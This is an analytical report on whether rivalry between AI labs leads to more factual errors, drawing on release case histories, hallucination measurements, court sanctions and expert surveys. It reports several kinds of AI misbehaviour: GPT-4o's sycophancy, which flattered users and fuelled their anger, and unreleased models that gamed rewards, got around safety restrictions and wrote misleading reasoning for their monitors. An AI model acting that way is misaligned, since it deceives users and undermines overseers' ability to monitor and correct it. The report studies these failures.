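Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

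OpenAI went by the users' reactions and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the faulty version reached a great many people within a few days.

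OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's replies on several measures, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

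An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 1.0 on the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.8 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight of the users' ratings relative to the main score, the totals are $1.0 + 0.4w$ for the honest reply and $0.8 + 0.9w$ for the flattering one. Training favours the flattering reply when $w$ is above 0.4, even though the honest reply has the higher main score.

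OpenAI also admitted in the same post that it had used its tests of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. So by the company's own account, a poor hallucination result would not normally have stopped a release in April 2025, which is consistent with its decision to release o3.

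OpenAI promised that its safety reviews would now formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measures or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add a test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models before launch, and explain the known limitations of each update. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover hallucination. But OpenAI did not say what hallucination rate would block a launch, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has kept its promise.

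OpenAI described the decision itself and called it wrong, so the case is strong evidence of how the company weighed a warning against good user ratings. It is weak evidence about rivalry, because even a monopolist selling subscriptions would want users to like its model, though a lab with close competitors has more reason to. The case is also only partly about factual error. A sycophantic model will often agree with a false belief, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer, but OpenAI published no figure for how many false statements the update added.

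### The "code red" after Gemini 3

Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 put OpenAI under more obvious pressure. Wrede (2025) reported in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* that the model beat OpenAI's flagship on benchmarks in several important categories, and that Google could put it directly into Search, while OpenAI was not yet profitable and depended on selling its models. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. According to preliminary figures that Kahn and colleagues cite, visits to Gemini's website rose by 14.3% to 1.35 billion in November, while ChatGPT's fell to 5.84 billion, still more than four times as many.

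On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". The technology news site The Information first reported the leaked memo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) gave a similar account from people familiar with it. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. The code red was to last eight weeks and end with a second large product update in late January.

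Executives soon confirmed the main points on the record. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, described the code red as a way to concentrate resources on one area. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds several times before. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI declared the earlier ones in response to the Chinese lab DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told them that Altman viewed a new competitor as something like a pandemic, to be fought before it could spread.

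### Whether OpenAI moved GPT-5.2 forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months. OpenAI also said business customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo.

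Tom Warren of The Verge, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, wrote that OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Warren, who relied on an anonymous source, gave the new date as 9 December, two days before the actual release.

Both accounts can be true. Simo denied that the code red had set the date, but she did not deny that competition had. A company can also finish a model before a rival's launch and then release it a week or two earlier than planned. If OpenAI had originally planned to release the model in December, it moved the date forward by at most 20 days. That is short compared with the many months it took to build the model, but it could be a large part of the time left for final checks.

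### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.2's errors

OpenAI published measurements of factual error with the model. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), it advertised 30% fewer replies containing errors than GPT-5.1, based on real questions from ChatGPT users with identifying details removed. The appendix has results both with and without web search, from which the shares of replies with at least one error follow by subtraction:

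| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |

The advertised improvement therefore applies only when the model can search the web. Without search, the new model gave about one fewer faulty reply in every 140. Other AI models checked the replies and probably missed some errors. Both models ran at their highest reasoning effort, which many users would not choose.

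OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) made more modest claims than the launch post. It described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better on hallucination. With web browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. Before release, OpenAI separately checked ChatGPT traffic for deception, which it defined to include made-up facts and citations as well as false reports of the model's own work. It found deception in 1.6% of cases, significantly less than for GPT-5.1.

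GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than earlier models on one test, in which OpenAI asked questions about images but left the images out. It was more likely to make up an answer, partly because some prompts demanded a particular form of reply, such as a single whole number, and the model followed that instruction instead of reporting that it had no image. Tests that give no credit for abstaining have a similar effect, but here the pressure to answer came from the prompt.

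The missing-image result was an early test of the promise OpenAI had made after the GPT-4o update. The company found the problem before launch, explained it publicly and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since users seldom forget to attach an image and then insist on a number, and the overall error rates had not risen. But the card's section on hallucination does not state what result would have stopped the release, so readers cannot tell how close GPT-5.2 came to that threshold.

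### What the code red gave priority to

Most of the projects Altman postponed were new sources of revenue. Besides advertising, they included an expansion of online shopping and, to a lesser extent, agents, according to Kahn and colleagues. No one has publicly reported that he took staff away from work on factual accuracy or safety. An employee working on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the code red was good for the product. In this case, pressure from Google may have moved people towards improving ChatGPT's answers.

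But a model can give better answers overall without giving fewer false ones. According to Bloomberg, Altman didn't say exactly which fixes should come first. The launch post for GPT-5.2 opens with ten test results on professional tasks, coding, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and deals with factual accuracy further down. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. Its share of error-free replies without search was 88.0%, up from 87.3%. The contrast shows which improvements OpenAI had to offer in December 2025, but not how it divided its effort, because the percentages measure different things and a score near its ceiling has less room to rise.

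The complaint that followed was about style. Search Engine Journal reported that Altman's later comments suggested GPT-5.2's writing had disappointed users who compared it with the older GPT-4.5. If OpenAI gave up some writing quality for progress in coding and office work, it traded one capability for another. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update but not GPT-5.2.

The case is therefore good evidence that a rival's launch can change what a lab works on within two weeks, and moderate evidence that it can change a release date. It provides almost no evidence that the change led to more factual errors. OpenAI reported slightly fewer errors, and nobody outside the company knows what another two weeks of work would have achieved.

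### Google's staged release of Gemini 4

Google was under pressure in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, and Google had gone more than seven months without a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class, according to Artificial Analysis. Google still gave both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users before the public. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon went first to cybersecurity defenders, through a programme called Fairwind, and became generally available on 10 November.

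Factual error is a very unlikely reason for either delay, since Argon and Carbon had the two lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis's tests. The choice of early users suggests that the reason was cybersecurity. Defenders could use the new model to look for weaknesses in computer systems before attackers had it. Even after the public release, Google kept a specialized version with fewer restrictions inside the Fairwind programme.

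By the time the public could use Carbon, it had lost first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had launched the day before. The dates suggest that Google had planned the timing rather than opened Carbon in response to Fable, because Argon and Carbon each went from limited to general release in 13 days.

A limited release also puts a lab at less of a competitive disadvantage than a full postponement. Google got publicity for taking first place in the ranking on 28 October, when only selected users could try the model. Customers who might have moved to a competitor knew that something better was coming and could wait two weeks for it. A lab can therefore add a safety stage and still compete for attention, so this kind of restraint is fairly easy. The same arrangement could help with factual errors if the early users included doctors, lawyers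 or librarians asked to look for false answers.

### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released

Some releases are delayed with no planned end. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

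Their reasons had little to do with ordinary factual error. Models trained with reinforcement learning had become better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions when cheating raised their score. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Such a model is producing false statements, but the danger is that its developers lose control of it. The article gives no hallucination rates for the unreleased models, which might be more accurate than the public ones.

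Models can learn both to cheat on tests and to guess when the score used in training leaves out something the developers care about. A lab that improves its scoring to prevent cheating might also reduce guessing, though the sources contain no claim that either company was doing so.

The employees spoke anonymously, and those who were more confident in the models may have been less inclined to talk. The companies replied on the record. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Six days after the article, Anthropic announced its pause on the general release of new advanced models.

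Many of the employees nevertheless feared that executives would later put profit ahead of safety, according to Mills. In November, both companies were known to have stronger models than the ones they sold, and each was only a few points from its rivals in the public rankings. Either could presumably have taken a clear lead by releasing one of these models, but rivalry had not forced them to. However, a company that holds back a model still keeps some of its competitive value, because it can use the model for its own research.

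Anthropic had also held back a model earlier. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. The delay didn't prevent the race, because OpenAI started it by launching ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Here too, the motive for the delay was a broad concern about safety, not the number of factual errors.

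It is harder to find a release that Anthropic hurried because of a rival. Claude Fable 5.1, which made slightly more errors than Fable 5, came out in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, but that is only a coincidence of dates. Fable 5.1 also had slightly more factual knowledge, which would be reason enough for many labs to release it even without a competitor. Anthropic's record may look better than OpenAI's partly because fewer of its internal decisions have become public.

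### What case histories can prove

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. Google's staged releases and Anthropic's pause show that a lab under competitive pressure can still delay a model, and the GPT-4o update shows that a lab does not always act on its own testers' doubts. Cases can also show how a lab reached a decision, which benchmark scores cannot. Without OpenAI's account of the update, outsiders would not know that the company had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

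To show that rivalry caused factual errors, a case would need evidence that the lab changed its plans because of a rival, that the released model made errors the original plan would have avoided, and that users were worse off as a result. None of the cases has all three. The code red involved a rival's launch and, according to an anonymous source, a changed release date, but OpenAI measured no overall rise in errors. OpenAI overrode a warning about the GPT-4o update, but the update has no known link to a rival. The Bard case involved both a rival and a false statement, but Google could have prevented the mistake by quickly checking its own advertisement.

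More case histories would not show whether pressure from rivals causes failures if every case was chosen because the release failed. Suppose that labs make 50 releases, 40 of them within a month after a rival's launch, and that one release in ten fails whatever the timing. About five releases will fail, four of them soon after a rival's launch. A reader who looks only at those failures would conclude that rivalry makes failure more likely, although the failure rate in this example is the same with or without a recent rival launch.

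No one can know how accurate GPT-5.2 would have been if Google had not released Gemini 3. OpenAI might have used the extra weeks before the original launch date to remove errors or to improve the model's coding. It might also have launched a weaker model on that date, since without Gemini 3 there would have been no code red and fewer people working on ChatGPT. The best substitute for this missing comparison would be internal records from many releases, including uneventful ones, that give each model's planned release date, actual release date and known error rate. The labs have such records but have not published them.

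Factual errors are also less likely than other failures to become case histories. OpenAI could see the GPT-4o problem in its users' reactions within a weekend, because many people notice when they are being flattered. If a rushed model gave two more wrong dates in every hundred than a carefully finished one, most users would believe the wrong dates.

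## Surveys, purchasing and court records on the cost of errors

Competition gives a lab a reason to reduce factual errors if customers notice them and leave, or if the lab has to pay for the harm. Many users notice errors and complain, but public data on traffic and sales do not show that they switch suppliers as a result. When false answers have ended up in court, judges have mostly penalized the people who relied on them. In May 2026, however, a German court held Google responsible for false statements in its search summaries.

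### What users say about errors

In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, conducted by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. The most common worry was unreliability, which people raised in 26.7% of the interviews. This category includes hallucinations, fake citations and the burden of checking answers. Jobs and the economy came second at 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy third at 21.9%.

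Claude sorted the study's interviews by subject, and one interview could count towards several worries. About 21,500 people mentioned unreliability, but nobody knows how many of them considered it their most serious worry. The study therefore does not show that unreliability is users' top concern, although some reports have called it that.

The sample also leaves out the people who matter most to the question of competition, because anyone who had closed a Claude account over false answers received no invitation. Those who took part were mostly satisfied, and 81% said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they wanted from it. One employee in Brazil "had to take photos to convince the AI it was wrong" but still had an account. Participants talked about AI in general, and Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products, so readers cannot tell from the published answers which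 company's customers complained most.

### What users do

Lawyers are a useful group to watch because judges have publicly penalized invented citations since 2023. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students employed by firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The publicity evidently did not drive them away from AI. It may still have led some to switch from one lab to another, which is what competition requires, but total use does not measure switching.

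Web traffic is just as hard to interpret. Gemini's website gained visits and ChatGPT's lost them in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That model had a slightly higher hallucination rate than OpenAI's GPT-5 but a lower error rate. The shift in visits is therefore consistent both with people not minding guesses and with people rewarding fewer errors, though most visitors had probably seen neither rate.

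Software developers can switch models more easily than most customers. OpenRouter's traffic has spread across more labs, which shows that developers there are not locked in. But Raman and colleagues compared that traffic with ratings from human votes, which do not measure factual accuracy separately.

Users may prefer a less truthful model for a while, as they seemed to in OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update. The test is better evidence about flattery than about confidence, but a confident falsehood also disappoints users only when they find out it is false, whereas "I don't know" disappoints them at once. Ratings that a lab collects right after a reply will miss most of that later disappointment.

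### What fewer errors are worth to a business

A business can check each answer, at a cost of $k$, or rely on it and lose $H$ whenever it is false. If $e$ is the chance that an answer is false, the cheaper of these choices costs

$$\min(k,\; eH)$$

Suppose that a check takes three minutes of an employee's time, costs three dollars and catches every error. Halving the error rate from 4% to 2% would then save these amounts:

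| Harm from relying on a false answer (dollars) | Cost per answer at 4% errors | Cost per answer at 2% errors | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20, without checking | 0.10, without checking | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.00, with checking | 2.00, without checking | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3.00, with checking | 3.00, with checking | 0 |

The business with the most to lose gains nothing from the more accurate model, because it has to check every answer either way. It could stop checking only if the error rate fell below 0.1%. The business with moderate stakes saves a dollar per answer, which is a lot compared with the four cents OpenAI charges for a thousand tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra. The example leaves out the work of replacing bad answers, which gives even a business that checks everything some reason to want fewer of them.

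Businesses with moderate stakes should therefore be willing to pay for reliability, and labs act as if some are. OpenAI, for example, has advertised a lower error rate and a result on a legal benchmark that penalizes hallucination. But to choose a model for its reliability, a buyer needs to know how often each model errs on the buyer's own work, and public tests such as AA-Omniscience are a poor guide to that.

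There is also a good case that business customers mainly buy capability, speed and low prices, as OpenAI's launch claims for GPT-6.2 and the autumn's price cuts suggest. When Anthropic asked people what AI had already done for them, the largest group, 32%, described faster work, and many of these were developers talking about software. Only 7.2% mentioned pulling together research, where false statements do particular damage. Programmers can test the code, so a model that errs often but works quickly may still be the better purchase for them.

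The evidence for this second case is somewhat stronger, though it comes mostly from what labs advertise and what users say they value. In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models guessed far less than their rivals, which might have offered a better test. But Google had also launched Gemini 4 Argon at a much lower price, so if it gained customers, nobody could easily tell whether they came for the accuracy or the price.

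### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, most often citations of nonexistent cases. The database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The sometimes-quoted figure of 1,598 American cases by June 2026 must be wrong, because it exceeds the American count in October. It is probably a worldwide count, since *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 decisions worldwide on 4 June.

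American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October. Canadian courts flagged fictitious citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, according to National Magazine (2026). The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in about three quarters of these decisions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed its hundredth suspected or confirmed British case in October.

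This growth does not mean that models have become less accurate, because the count also depends on how many people use AI to write filings and how carefully judges and opponents check them. American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If models had become half as likely to invent a citation in that time, AI use and detection together would have had to rise almost thirtyfold to produce the same increase. Charlotin also cautions that the database does not track all fake citations, and it includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

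### Who pays for them

The cost of fabricated citations falls on lawyers and litigants, and it is usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer. These figures, which can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties, had a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found that deleting the fake citations while leaving the legal claims in place amounted to a cover-up. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That month a Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in the country according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

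AI errors in court filings can harm clients as well as cost lawyers money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A client can lose the whole claim through a sanction like that. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, where the person appealing had the most at stake.

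Consultancies have also paid for errors of this kind. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented references. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model to help prepare the report, but the refund came from Deloitte.

Even if courts had made the labs pay all 158 recorded American sanctions, the amounts would hardly have mattered to them. If each had been as large as the Oregon sanction, they would have totaled $17.4 million, which Google's parent company took in about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Through these sanctions, courts have measured only a small part of the total harm from false answers.

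### Why liability usually falls on the user

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for what it says, whatever tool produced the text. American courts apply this rule even when the tool was made for lawyers. In an April 2026 case, a lawyer had used a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court held that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

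The rule is sensible because a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and knows what is at stake in the case, while the lab never sees the filing. Judges also punish what lawyers do after someone points out the problem. Vaquill cites two appeals courts that said they would probably or possibly have been more lenient if the lawyers had been frank about it.

The reasoning is weaker for people without a lawyer, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. They often turn to a chatbot because they cannot get a lawyer, and they may not know how to check whether a case exists. National Magazine argues that every institutional response in Canada has targeted users rather than AI companies, and that the number of cases has kept rising. This shows that warning and punishing users has not been enough, though it does not prove that holding the labs liable would work better.

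Suing a lab is difficult. The loss from one false answer is often smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, and the lab can disclaim responsibility for accuracy in its contract with the customer. It may also be unclear which lab to sue. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as unidentified or implied. Where it names one, ChatGPT is the most common, with about 57 entries, followed by Claude with 14. These numbers partly reflect how many people use each product, so buyers cannot use them to compare the labs' accuracy.

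Someone falsely described in a model's answer has a different kind of claim, because they never agreed to the lab's terms and had no chance to check the answer. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the answer, and the court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong.

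### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A year later, a Munich court was much less willing to accept the idea that users should check. Two related publishing companies had found that when someone typed a company name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search then described signs of dubious practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with other firms, and the main source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

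On 28 May 2026 the court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. German law normally protects search engines, which have to act only once they learn of an obvious violation in somebody else's content. The court held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. It reasoned that the AI had worded and structured the overview itself, that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages, and that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

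Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate even for people who read no further, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Without a claim against Google, the publishers might also have had no remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

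In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Google described the errors as specific and narrowly defined. The Decoder (2026) noted that Google again argued in its statement that people can verify the answers.

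Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour in a case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin case was about trademarks, and its summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. On this reading, a company takes on more legal risk the further its AI's answer departs from the sources, which gives it a direct reason to reduce hallucination.

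The Munich ruling, however, covers only a small share of factual errors, because it protects companies from damaging falsehoods about themselves. A wrong date or an invented book title usually damages nobody's reputation, and a reader who believed it has no claim under the ruling. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. If later courts require checks only after a complaint, a company could wait for complaints and correct one answer at a time. The case also involved a company that offered its own AI to the public, so the court did not decide what happens when a lab supplies a model to another firm that presents the answers as its own.

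Google had begun to reduce guessing by February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ruling came too late to explain why it started. The ruling might have influenced later models, though there is no public evidence that it did.

### What experts expect from competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about harm on a much larger scale than the individual errors that users and judges see. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

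For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. These were the average ratings for two of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures against them:

| Risk | Severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
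|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Both were among the five most severe risks. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". This is close to the claim that rivalry increases errors. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from competition at about 7% if pragmatic, cost-effective measures are taken.

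Small losses from false information could also add up to a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion, spread over a billion users and five years, is $20 per person per year, which is too little to make many customers leave any lab.

The scores of the five most severe risks differ by only 0.05, so their order means little. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialize in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. When all the experts could pick their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five they chose most often. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

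Even a larger or more representative panel would be poor evidence of what labs have done, because the experts were predicting harm and few of them can have seen how a lab decided on a release. Their agreement shows that many informed people find the mechanism plausible, but it does not amount to 272 separate observations, because the experts read one another's reasons and many probably knew the same news stories and economic arguments. The category also combines companies with states, and ordinary factual mistakes with far more dangerous failures, so its rating does not measure how much rivalry adds to a model's error rate.

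For nearly all of these risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators, and judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. Americans also seem reluctant to leave the matter to the companies. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But people can distrust a company's decisions and still pay for its product, so this figure does not show how many customers a lab will lose because of its errors.
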